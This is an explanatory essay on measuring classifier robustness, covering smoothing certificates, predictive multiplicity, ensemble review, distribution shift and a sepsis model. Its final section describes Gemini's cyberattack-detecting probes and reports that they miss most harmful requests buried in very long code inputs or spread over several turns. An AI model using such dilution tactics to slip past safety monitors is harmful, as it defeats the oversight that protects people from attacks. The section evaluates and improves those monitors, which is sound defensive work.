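For insurance claims, the assumption about r is a harder problem than the computation. Zhao and colleagues believe that some minimum distance between classes exists wherever inputs have a physical meaning, as photographs do. But an honest customer and a fraudster can submit claims with the same amount, policy age and history. The distance between the classes is then zero, and a cell containing both claims has no single true label, however small it is. The insurer could still use the weighting, but it would have to estimate the proportion of fraud in each cell from investigated claims.

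### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size alters the label of a particular case. Randomised smoothing is a widely known way to obtain certificates. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed it for classifiers of any internal structure.

The idea follows from the formula for linear classifiers. If a case lies at distance d from a flat boundary, a share p = Φ(d/σ) of its noisy copies keep their label. Someone who knows only p can therefore work backwards to the distance:

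d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For a curved boundary this would not be the true distance. The solution is to replace the original classifier with a smoothed one, which labels each case by the majority vote of the original over many noisy copies. For the smoothed classifier, σ · Φ⁻¹(p) is a safe distance whatever the shape of the original boundary. To label and certify one case, a program goes through four steps:

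1. It makes a small batch of copies of the case, adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and takes the most common label as the candidate.
2. It makes a much larger new batch and counts how many copies get the candidate label. (Using the first batch again would favour a label that had won by luck.)
3. From this count it calculates p, a lower confidence limit on the candidate's true share.
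4. If p is above one half, it returns the candidate label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it declines to give a label.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies of a claim "fraudulent". The lower limit on the probability of that label, at 99.9% confidence, is about 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the insurer has scaled each feature by its standard deviation, one feature could change by 0.64 standard deviations, or four features by 0.32 each, and the smoothed label would stay the same.

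The proof depends on finding the worst possible boundary. Many differently shaped regions could contain 90% of the noisy copies of a claim. Moving the claim shifts all the copies, and some of them leave the region. For a shift of a given length, the region that loses the most copies is the one with a flat edge perpendicular to the shift. This flat boundary is the worst case, so the linear formula gives a limit that holds for all others. After a shift of 0.3 in the example, at least Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or 75%, of the copies would still get the "fraudulent" label. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to one half, so the certificate does not cover larger shifts.

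A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same under every change within its radius, including one that a fraudster has carefully chosen. Sampling cannot guarantee this. But a certified label can still be wrong, and the program that labels every claim "honest" would get the largest radius the method can give for every claim, including fraudulent ones. If the insurer has true labels for its test claims, it could report the share that are both certified and correctly labelled.

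The certificate also does not cover larger changes. Typing an extra zero in the amount, or filling a blank policy age with the average, can easily move a claim by several standard deviations. A larger σ allows larger radii, but it makes the smoothed classifier less able to distinguish claims that differ, so its accuracy tends to fall.

A radius of this sort is unsuitable for measuring some changes. Tilting a photograph slightly alters thousands of pixels and may count as a very large distance, though a person would hardly notice. Recording "theft" instead of "fire" changes a category, not a distance. Smoothing can be adapted to some of these cases. According to *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the method requires neither continuous data nor normally distributed noise, and the paper extends it to wrong labels in the training data. Each certificate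 still covers only the type of change it was proved for.

A certificate can greatly understate how stable a decision is under ordinary noise. With 100 features and an independent error of 0.1 standard deviations in each, the total change typically has a length of about 1, which is outside the certified radius of 0.64. Yet if the boundary were flat and 0.64 away, such noise would almost never push the input across it, because hardly any of the change would be toward the boundary. An insurer worried about blurry scans would therefore learn more from sampling. Certificates, which take 10,000 runs of the classifier per claim in this example, are easier to justify when the concern is customers who experiment with their claims.

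### Changing the probabilities instead of the input

All these tests alter the input. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, instead alter the probabilities that the classifier has learned, and ask how wrong those probabilities could be before the label of a given case would change.

Their method applies to generative classifiers, which estimate a joint probability p(c, f) for every class c and combination of features f, and then choose the class with the highest value. They mix the learned distribution with an arbitrary other one, giving the other a weight of ε:

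(1 − ε) · p + ε · p*

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some choice of p* can overturn it. The worst p* puts all its probability on the same features with the rival class, which leads to a short formula:

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ is the joint probability of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up.

The size of the error in the learned distribution that could overturn a label, ε, differs from the classifier's confidence in that label. Suppose 0.4% of all claims share a combination of features, and 75% of these are fraudulent. The joint probabilities are 0.3% and 0.1%, and ε is about 0.2%. A rarer combination occurs in 0.01% of claims, of which 90% are fraudulent, so the joint probabilities are 0.009% and 0.001%, and ε is about 0.008%. The classifier is more confident about the rarer claim, but a much smaller error could overturn its label. That seems sensible,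 since the 90% may rest on a handful of past cases.

Detavernier and De Bock compared two robustness measures of this type with five common measures of uncertainty, including the classifier's own confidence. They generated artificial data with three classes and four features, trained simple classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 cases, and in some runs drew the training data from a different distribution than the 1,000 test cases. They used each measure to rank the test cases from most to least trustworthy, then checked how accurate the classifier was on the top part of the ranking. The robustness measures did about as well as the others when the training set was relatively large and came from the right distribution. With less training data or a different distribution, they did better than the others and their results varied less between training sets.

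The test was small, with four features of two to four values each. These allow only 72 combinations, so even 100 training cases cover many of them. With hundreds of features, each exact combination would have a tiny probability, and ε would be useful only for ranking cases, if at all. The method also works by altering a joint distribution, which many classifiers lack because they estimate only the probability of fraud given the features. The researchers want to better understand why the method works and to test it on real data and deep networks.

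### When a new model replaces the old one

Developers often refit a classifier, for example to include recent claims. Churn is the flip rate between the old model and the new one, meaning the share of cases whose label changes. Suppose the insurer's new model is wrong on 2.2% of claims instead of 2.4%. It might correct the old model's errors on 1.2% of claims and make new errors on 1.0%, for a churn of 2.2%. The accuracy report would show 200 fewer errors a month, although 2,200 claims would get a different label.

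Some churn is the purpose of an update. But labels can change even if the developer has learned nothing new, because there is usually more than one good model for the same data. Retraining a neural network from another random seed, for example, can move the boundary and leave the number of errors nearly the same. Researchers call the collection of such models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film. Formally, it contains every model f of a given type whose error is at most a tolerance ε above that of a reference model f₀:

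error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε

(This ε is a tolerance on errors and has no connection with the mixing weight in robustness quantification.)

A problem has predictive multiplicity when models in this set give the same case different labels. Under the definition in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), one such case is enough. Almost any realistic problem would qualify, so it is more useful to measure how many cases are affected.

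### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), proposed two measures. Both start from a baseline model h₀, normally the one in use, and compare it with every model g in the Rashomon set R over n cases:

ambiguity = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over g in R of 1[ g(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) ]

discrepancy = max over g in R of (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ g(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) ]

Ambiguity is the share of cases that at least one competing model would label differently from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of labels that would change if the organisation switched to a single competing model. If three competitors each disagree with the baseline on two claims out of ten, with no overlap, discrepancy is 20% because any one switch changes two labels, while ambiguity is 60% because six claims are disputed in total.

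A manager about to replace a model would want to know the discrepancy, since it is the worst possible churn. As with flips between two runs, it cannot exceed the two models' combined error rates. For the insurer, with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, this limit is 4.9% (2.4% for the baseline plus 2.5% for the competitor). Ambiguity is more relevant to a customer who wants to know whether an equally good model would have decided the claim differently. It has no such limit, because different models can disagree on different cases, and a large enough set of models can cover all of them.

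The figures can be high on real data. Marx and colleagues analysed records from COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports their finding that a competing model only 1% less accurate could disagree on over 17% of the predictions, and that 44% of the predictions depended on the choice of model. For violent offences, Marx and colleagues found that models within 1% of the baseline's error gave conflicting labels to 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white ones.

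These are worst-case figures, because the researchers used optimisation to search for the models that disagreed most with the baseline. A developer who simply refitted the model would probably see less change. Raising the tolerance or adding models to the set can increase ambiguity but never reduce it, so ambiguity figures from two studies are comparable only if both used the same tolerance and type of model.

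Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), extended both measures from labels to scores by counting the cases whose estimated risk changes by at least some amount δ. This suits an insurer that uses the score itself, for instance to decide which claims to investigate first. They also interpret ambiguity as the share of cases an organisation would have to handle some other way if it refused to automate any case on which the models conflict. Few organisations could handle 44% of their cases that way.

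### Using disagreement to choose cases for review

A cheaper approach is to send only the least stable cases to a person. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate tested a rule of this kind in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2 September 2026). The rule combines several models with small changes to the input, so it deals with both kinds of instability.

The rule uses an ensemble, a group of models whose scores one averages. For M models f₁ to f_M and S slightly altered versions v₁ to v_S of a case x, the consistency score is

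c(x) = | f̄(x) − ½ | − (1/MS) · Σₖ Σⱼ | fₖ(x) − fₖ(vⱼ) |

The consistency score is the score margin of the average f̄ minus the average amount by which the individual models' scores move when the input changes slightly. Suppose three models score a claim at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and small changes to the claim move the scores by 0.05 on average. The ensemble's margin is 0.20, so the consistency score is 0.15. If the insurer had set the limit at 0.25, this claim would go to an investigator.

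Banerjee and colleagues used four datasets. In two of them, language models judged whether a film review was positive (SST-2) or whether two sentences had the same meaning (MRPC). The other two were tables, from which the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 (Adult) or would open a term deposit at a bank (Bank Marketing). They turned each table row into a sentence so that a language model could read it. For each dataset, they trained many models that differed only in their random seeds and kept 100 whose error was within three percentage points of the best. They then drew 500 random ensembles of each size (1, 3, 5, 10 and 30 models). They made the small changes to the numbers a language model uses to represent a text, not to its wording.

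To set the limit, they raised it as far as possible while keeping the share of cases sent for review within 15 percentage points of the ensemble's error rate. They counted a missed error whenever a wrong label went through without review. For MRPC and a language model called BERT, adding up the outcomes in the paper's tables gives these shares of all cases:

| Models in the ensemble | Missed errors | Sent for review | Reviewed although the label was right |
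|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 29.5% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 30.6% | 19.5% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 31.0% | 19.4% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 38.0% | 25.3% |

Going from one model to 30 cut missed errors by more than half and increased reviews by about half. (One passage in the paper describes reviews as decreasing with ensemble size, but the paper's table shows an increase.) Three models were enough to achieve most of the gain. The pattern was similar but weaker on SST-2, where going from one model to 30 reduced missed errors from 3.2% to 2.1% and raised reviews from 15.4% to 19.1%.

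Larger ensembles also made the outcome for a case (whether the label was right and whether it went to review) depend less on chance. The outcome with a single MRPC model matched that of the full set of 100 models 73% of the time, compared with 91% for 30 models.

The MRPC test set has only 408 cases, so the drop from 6.8% to 2.7% amounts to about 17 fewer missed errors, with 42 more reviews. More importantly, the limit stayed fixed as the ensemble grew, so some of the improvement must come from reviewing more cases. A fairer comparison would raise the limit for the single model until it also sent 31% of cases to review, and then count the errors it missed. The jump to 38% for all 100 models is partly due to a slightly stricter limit.

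They also assume that human reviewers are always right. If reviewers were wrong about one case in ten, the final error rate would be about 8.9% with one model and 5.8% with 30. The ensemble would keep a smaller advantage.

The paper includes a theorem that a finite ensemble will, with high probability, give a stable case nearly as high a score as the full Rashomon set would. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of models and altered inputs increases. Banerjee and colleagues call the bound conservative. Suppose every model's score for a given case lies within 0.05 of the average, and the ensemble's consistency score must be accurate to 0.01, the tolerance in the experiments. One of the bound's three terms is then 2 · exp(−M/200), where M is the number of models. This term exceeds 1 for an ensemble of 30 and falls to 5% only at about 740 models. The experiments therefore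 support the use of small ensembles much better than the theorem does.

It is less clear how much the second term of the score contributes. For MRPC with ten models, the rate at which pairs of models disagreed had a rank correlation of 0.893 in absolute value with the consistency score and 0.884 with the ensemble's margin alone. The difference was larger with five models (0.885 against 0.851), but an organisation that cannot run hundreds of altered inputs per case would lose little by averaging a few models and using the margin.

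### When every model agrees and is wrong

Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the insurer's past investigators never caught a certain kind of staged accident, the training data label those claims "honest", and a hundred models will classify them as honest with high confidence. Testing small changes to the input may not reveal the problem either, since such claims may lie far from every model's boundary.

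Banerjee and colleagues accept the point. In their MRPC test, about 1.6% of cases were errors that escaped review both with a single model and with all 100. Adding more models of the same type had almost no effect on these errors. The 100 models shared a pretrained starting point and training data, so they had less chance to differ than models from separate developers might have.

Agreement between the models was still informative. About 33% of the cases that the full set of models flagged for review had a wrong label, compared with 2.7% of the rest. A reviewer who can check only some of the cases would therefore find far more errors by starting with the unstable ones, but it would be a mistake to treat the others as verified.

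Estimating the shared errors requires checking cases on which the models agree, preferably chosen at random. The insurer misses 500 frauds a month among the 93,600 claims it pays without investigation. If it investigated 500 of those claims at random each month and recognised every fraud, it would find only two or three. Over a year it would find about 32, enough to estimate roughly how much fraud the classifier misses but too few to show in detail why.

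## Distribution shift and what counts as moderate

Noise tests slightly alter cases that an organisation already has. But an insurer that expands abroad, or becomes the target of a new fraud scheme, receives claims that differ as a group from the ones it tested on. This is distribution shift, which means that the joint distribution of inputs and labels in use differs from the one in testing. Any classifier that stays in service for years will face some shift, so a useful claim of reliability has to cover at least moderate shift. It also has to state which shifts count as moderate, because the word has no meaning otherwise.

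### What can change

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability that the next claim has features x and correct label y. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

The first version describes how common each kind of claim is and how often claims of that kind are fraudulent. The second describes how common fraud is and what fraudulent and honest claims look like. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking datasets, defines three types of shift by which factor changes and which stays fixed:

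- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. The insurer takes over a travel company and receives more travel claims, but a given travel claim is as likely to be fraudulent as before.
- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. The insurer publicises some prosecutions and many fraudsters give up, but those who remain send in the same kinds of claim.
- In concept shift, P(y | x) changes and P(x) does not. Honest customers lose fewer phones while a gang starts inventing such losses, so the insurer receives the same number of phone claims but more of them are fraudulent.

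These types overlap because they come from two different ways of factoring the joint distribution P(x, y). If fraud becomes rarer everywhere, a claim with given features is also less likely to be fraudulent, so label shift usually changes P(y | x) too. DataEval adds that real shifts often involve all three types at once. The distinction is still useful because each type makes different figures unreliable and needs a different correction.

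### The same classifier with different results

Suppose fraud falls from 5% of claims to 2%. Under pure label shift, the insurer's classifier still flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the honest ones, but its monthly results change:

| | Fraud at 5% | Fraud at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| Honest claims flagged | 1,900 | 1,960 |
| Precision | 70% | 48% |
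| Overall error rate | 2.4% | 2.2% |

More than half of the investigations now involve honest customers, although the program has not changed. The overall error rate has improved slightly because the classifier is most accurate on honest claims. A manager who watched only that rate would see no problem.

The scores are also out of date. If they were well calibrated before, a score of 0.8 meant odds of 4 to 1 that the claim was fraudulent. The fall in fraud multiplies the odds for every claim by (2/98) / (5/95), or about 0.39, so the odds are now about 1.55 to 1 and the probability is 61%. Since the factor is the same for every claim, the insurer can correct the scores without refitting the model. If it wants to flag only claims that are more likely than not to be fraudulent, it can raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.72. To do either, it needs to know the new share of fraud.

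Covariate shift can change the overall error rate, as the earlier move from motor to travel claims did. Another insurer's classifier might mislabel 2% of claims from online forms and 12% of handwritten ones. If 90% of claims are online and 10% are handwritten, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. If the website breaks down and the mix becomes 60% online and 40% handwritten, the rate doubles to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%.

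If an organisation publishes its error rate for each group, anyone can work out the overall rate for a new mix of groups. The calculation fails if the cases within a group also change, for instance because the handwritten claims now come from another country.

Concept shift can make a classifier miss more fraud without changing anything the insurer normally sees. Suppose the first insurer receives 10,000 claims a month for lost phones, and its classifier labels them all honest. At first 100 of them are fraudulent, but then the gang raises this to 2,000. The classifier flags the same 6,400 claims as before, and investigators still find that 70% of these are fraudulent. But the number of missed frauds has risen from 500 to 2,400, and the false negative rate from 10% to 35%. The insurer can discover this only by checking claims that it would normally have paid, which is a monitoring problem.

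### Setting a limit on distance

One way to define moderate shift is to choose a measure of distance between distributions and set a maximum. Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It leads to a simple guarantee, which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe as typical of the classical theory. For a classifier f, a test distribution P and a distribution in use Q:

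| error_Q(f) − error_P(f) | ≤ TV(P, Q)

The bound holds because "the classifier mislabels the next case" is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q cannot differ by more than the largest such difference over all events.

The guarantee is very loose. When the share of handwritten claims rises from 10% to 40%, the total variation distance is 0.3. The bound therefore allows the error rate to rise from 3% to 33%, but it actually rises only to 6%. If the second insurer wanted to guarantee an error rate below 5% from this bound alone, it could let the share of handwritten claims rise only to 12%. Using the group error rates, it could let the share rise to almost 30%.

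No better bound is possible from the distance alone. A classifier that was always right about online claims and always wrong about handwritten ones would go from 10% errors to 40%, the full 30 points. The bound uses no information about where the errors are, so it has to cover that classifier too. With hundreds of features, the insurer would also struggle to estimate the distance between last year's claims and this year's, and it could not do so at all without labels for both.

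A distance designed for the data at hand can be more useful. Justin, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts*, work with survey answers and administrative records, where rewording a question can change how people respond. They assign costs to changes in the recorded values and allow any set of changes whose total cost stays within a budget. They then look for the decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no tests on the features) that gets the most cases right under the worst allowed changes:

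max over trees π of [ min over allowed changes ξ of Σᵢ 1[ π(xᵢ + ξᵢ) = yᵢ ] ]

An insurer could let changes to the stated cause of a loss use little of the budget, because customers describe causes in different ways, and make changes to the age of the policy use a lot of it, because the insurer knows the age from its own files. Justin and colleagues also connect the budget to a statistical hypothesis test, which gives the user a principled way to set it. In scenarios where the shift was known, their tree's largest gains over an ordinary optimal tree, across several datasets, were 12.48% in worst-case accuracy and 4.85% in average accuracy. The gains were similar when the settings were somewhat wrong.

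### Listing the conditions

A simpler definition lists the situations the classifier has to handle, such as particular sites, devices or months. The insurer might promise an error rate below 5% on claims from its three largest countries, on receipts from the ten most common phone models, and in each of the twelve months after release. An auditor can test this promise without estimating a distance, by collecting labelled claims from each situation and counting errors.

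Researchers build many benchmarks the same way. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* contains 15 classification tasks from fields such as finance and healthcare, each with its own shift. FMoW-WILDS tests satellite image classifiers on images from later years than the training data and scores them by their accuracy in the region where it is lowest. An organisation also has to decide whether the promised figure is an average over the list or a limit for every item on it, because an average can be good even when one month in twelve is bad.

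Like any robustness requirement, the list also has to name the measure that must hold, because the same shift can barely affect one measure and seriously affect another. If the insurer's fraud rate ranged from 1% to 8%, its classifier's overall error rate would stay between 2.1% and 2.6%, but its precision would vary from 31% to 80%.

A list gives no guarantee about situations that are not on it. A classifier that works on ten phone models will probably work on an eleventh, but testing it on the ten does not establish this.

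### Finding the smallest shift that does damage

In the third approach, the tester sets a limit on the error rate and calculates the smallest shift that could push the classifier past it. If that shift is large, the classifier is stable.

The s-value, from Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, applies this idea to any statistical quantity θ. It measures the size of a shift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities P and the original ones P₀, with the average taken over cases from P. The s-value comes from the closest distribution at which θ reaches zero:

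s = max over P of exp(−KL(P‖P₀)), subject to θ(P) = 0

The s-value lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough to bring the estimate to zero. Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same fitted slope (0.5) and the same p-value (0.002) but look very different on a graph. Their s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. In the last two, no reweighting of the data could bring the slope to zero. The p-value measures only the uncertainty from a small sample, so it cannot show this difference.

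To apply the s-value to a classifier, one can let θ be the error limit minus the error rate. For the insurer with handwritten claims, an error rate of 3% and a limit of 5% give an s-value of about 0.99. The value is this high because both percentages are small. The closest harmful distribution gives more weight to the cases the classifier already gets wrong, until they make up 5% of the total. The s-value therefore depends only on the error rate and the limit, and any other classifier with a 3% error rate would get the same value under the same limit. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, but note that the right threshold depends on the shifts one expects. By that standard, this classifier would trigger a warning unless the limit were above about 32%.

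Their directional version is much more informative. It lets the distribution of one chosen variable change and keeps everything else the same for each value of that variable. If only the mix of online and handwritten claims can change, the error rate reaches the 5% limit when 30% of claims are handwritten, which gives a directional s-value of 0.86. A limit of 15% would give a value of 0, because the error rate would be 12% even if every claim were handwritten. For most readers, "the limit holds until 30% of claims are handwritten" is a better way to report the result than 0.86, and an auditor can compare it with the insurer's records.

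Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, include changes to the cases themselves as well as changes in how common they are. Every case starts with a weight of 1. The tester may move its features by a squared distance d and change its weight to w, with the average weight staying at 1, at a cost of

θ₁ · w · d + θ₂ · φ(w), where φ(w) = w log w − w + 1

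The penalty is zero for leaving a case's weight at 1, 0.39 θ₂ for doubling it and θ₂ for removing the case. A classifier's stability is the lowest average penalty at which its error rate (or another measure of loss) reaches the limit, so here a higher number is better. If θ₁ is infinite, the features cannot move, and the measure reduces to one like the s-value. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights are fixed, and the measure considers only corrupted data.

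The researchers trained small neural networks on California census records for 2,000 people to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. By this measure, two training methods designed for robustness produced much more stable networks than ordinary training did. The method designed for corrupted inputs scored higher when the penalty for moving data points was low, and the one that emphasises difficult cases scored higher when the penalty for reweighting data points was low. We would hope for this pattern if the measure works, but it also shows that a classifier's rank depends on how the tester sets θ₁ and θ₂.

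They also allowed one feature at a time to move, with an error limit of 40%. The model was particularly sensitive to whether a record described the person as American Indian. The neural network classified 82% of people correctly overall, but only 72% in the worst-served racial group. Training that protected against changes in the American Indian feature raised that group's accuracy more than the alternatives they tried. The measure is probably most useful for finding weak points like this to investigate, since an overall value of, say, 0.2 would mean little to a claims manager.

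Both measures assume that future data will resemble a rearrangement of past data. The s-value can only reweight kinds of case already in the original distribution. Blanchet and colleagues' measure allows features to change but keeps every case's label fixed. If last year's data contain no staged phone losses, neither measure will reveal the risk they pose, even if a very small shift would introduce them. An organisation that expects concept shift has to describe it some other way, for example by asking investigators to invent plausible new schemes and adding these to its list of conditions.

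### Losses on benchmarks

Definitions of moderate shift would matter less if classifiers lost accuracy in a predictable way. For a while, research on images suggested they did. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other after applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to both. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

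The line was usually below the line of equal accuracy, so models lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount. If a shift lowered every model's transformed accuracy by 0.5, a model that was right 95% of the time would fall to 87%, and one at 90% would fall to 78%. For a standard set of small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a newer collection made in the same way, the line explained 99.7% of the variation between models (an R² of 0.997). For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. For animal photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.881 among models first trained on a large general image collection and 0.536 among models trained from scratch.

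Miller and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern, so a developer cannot rely on improving performance after a shift just by improving it on the original test set. The most serious exception concerned slides of breast tissue from different hospitals, whose staining and imaging procedures vary. Among models with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A buyer could not have used the original test results to tell which of these models would work at the new hospital.

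Tabular data, the kind an insurer has, provided further counterexamples. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, built a test collection called WhyShift from natural shifts in five tabular datasets. They found that changes in P(y | x) were the most common kind, although most research had concentrated on changes in P(x). They also found that the straight-line pattern breaks down under strong concept shift. For example, two fraud models may be equally accurate today even though one relies on the age of the policy and the other on the amount claimed. If fraudsters start using older policies, only the first model becomes less accurate, and the models' accuracy today does not show which one will be affected.

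Across 60,000 combinations of methods and settings, the algorithms designed to withstand shift performed no better than ordinary ones. Changing the type of model or tuning its settings affected performance more than changing the size of the shift that the algorithm prepared for. The gains that Justin and colleagues reported don't necessarily contradict this, because their trees prepared for a type of shift that they knew in advance, while Liu and colleagues used shifts that occurred naturally. Five datasets are too few to establish how common concept shift is, but the results suggest that an organisation should find out what changed before it pays for a "robust" algorithm.

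### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection and a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer on patients from elsewhere. They found that the model was poor at separating patients with sepsis from those without, and poorly calibrated. Other external validations found the same, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which studied two county emergency departments. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from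 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. AUROC here is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Epic released a second version in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital system could adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. All four had adjusted the new version before switching it on. For each system, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

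| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for catching 60% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86 for the new version in its own tests. Michigan's result was just below that range, and two of the others were well above it.

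Label shift does not explain the differences in precision. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, which on its own would lower precision, yet its precision was higher because the model raised far fewer false alarms there (on 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan). With Michigan's false alarm rate, MetroHealth's precision would have been about 6%. Wong and colleagues think sepsis was harder to predict in some hospitals' patients than in others'. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, and sepsis that patients arrive with is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay. Michigan and Oregon treat more complicated patients. If this explanation is right, even an ideal model would do worse at those two sites, so flaws in Epic's model do not account for all of the variation.

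The thresholds show most clearly the risk of copying a setting from one site to another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases, but it would also have raised fewer false alarms.

The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit, before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out because the model gives no dependable score in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the cases there.

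The study provides limited evidence about shift. Every site adjusted the model first, so the study does not show how much accuracy an unadjusted model loses when it moves to a new hospital. The data come from the period just after each launch, only two months in Emory's case, so they provide little evidence about later changes. The results may also be partly circular, because the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and cultures, and the model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large effect less likely.

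As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Very long inputs to Gemini

Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini language models is a good example of declaring shifts by name. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A second LLM could check every request, but that would take a lot of compute. The team therefore used probes, small classifiers that add very little compute because they read the numbers Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes while it processes a request.

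Before reporting results, the researchers listed the kinds of input that a probe had to handle and stated which ones it had seen in training. All probes trained on short requests and on conversations with several turns. Most did not train on long inputs. The long test inputs were mostly computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the harmful ones, the researchers had placed a request for an attack before, after or between blocks of ordinary code. They also tested ordinary traffic, harmless questions about security and deliberately disguised attacks. Some of the results were:

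| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (average) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| MultiMax probe (20 scorers) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
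| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The attention probe missed one in ten short attacks and almost nine in ten long ones. A test set of only short requests, however large, could not have revealed the higher miss rate on long attacks.

The failure comes from the way a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. A linear probe takes their average, so a harmful request of 100 tokens among 900,000 makes up only one nine-thousandth of the result. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that it has learned to treat as important. But the weights have to add up to one, and hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with small weights can still drown out the request. (One passage of the paper attributes too many false alarms on long inputs to the attention probe, but the results show the opposite problem.)

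The MultiMax design avoids dilution by taking the highest token score from each of several learned scorers. But the longer the input, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score highly. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a 1,000-token request would have a 0.1% chance of causing one, and a million-token request would have a 63% chance. One version of MultiMax caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs. The researchers had also set each probe's threshold using only short inputs, which may have made this worse.

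The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest, so a short harmful passage still stands out but a single odd token matters less. Trained without long inputs, it missed 3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long inputs. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

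A list of conditions is more useful than one overall figure, as the paper's summary measure shows. The measure is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. By this measure, the two probes differed modestly, with an error of 3.53% for the attention probe and 2.64% for the rolling probe, even though the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and the rolling probe missed 3%.

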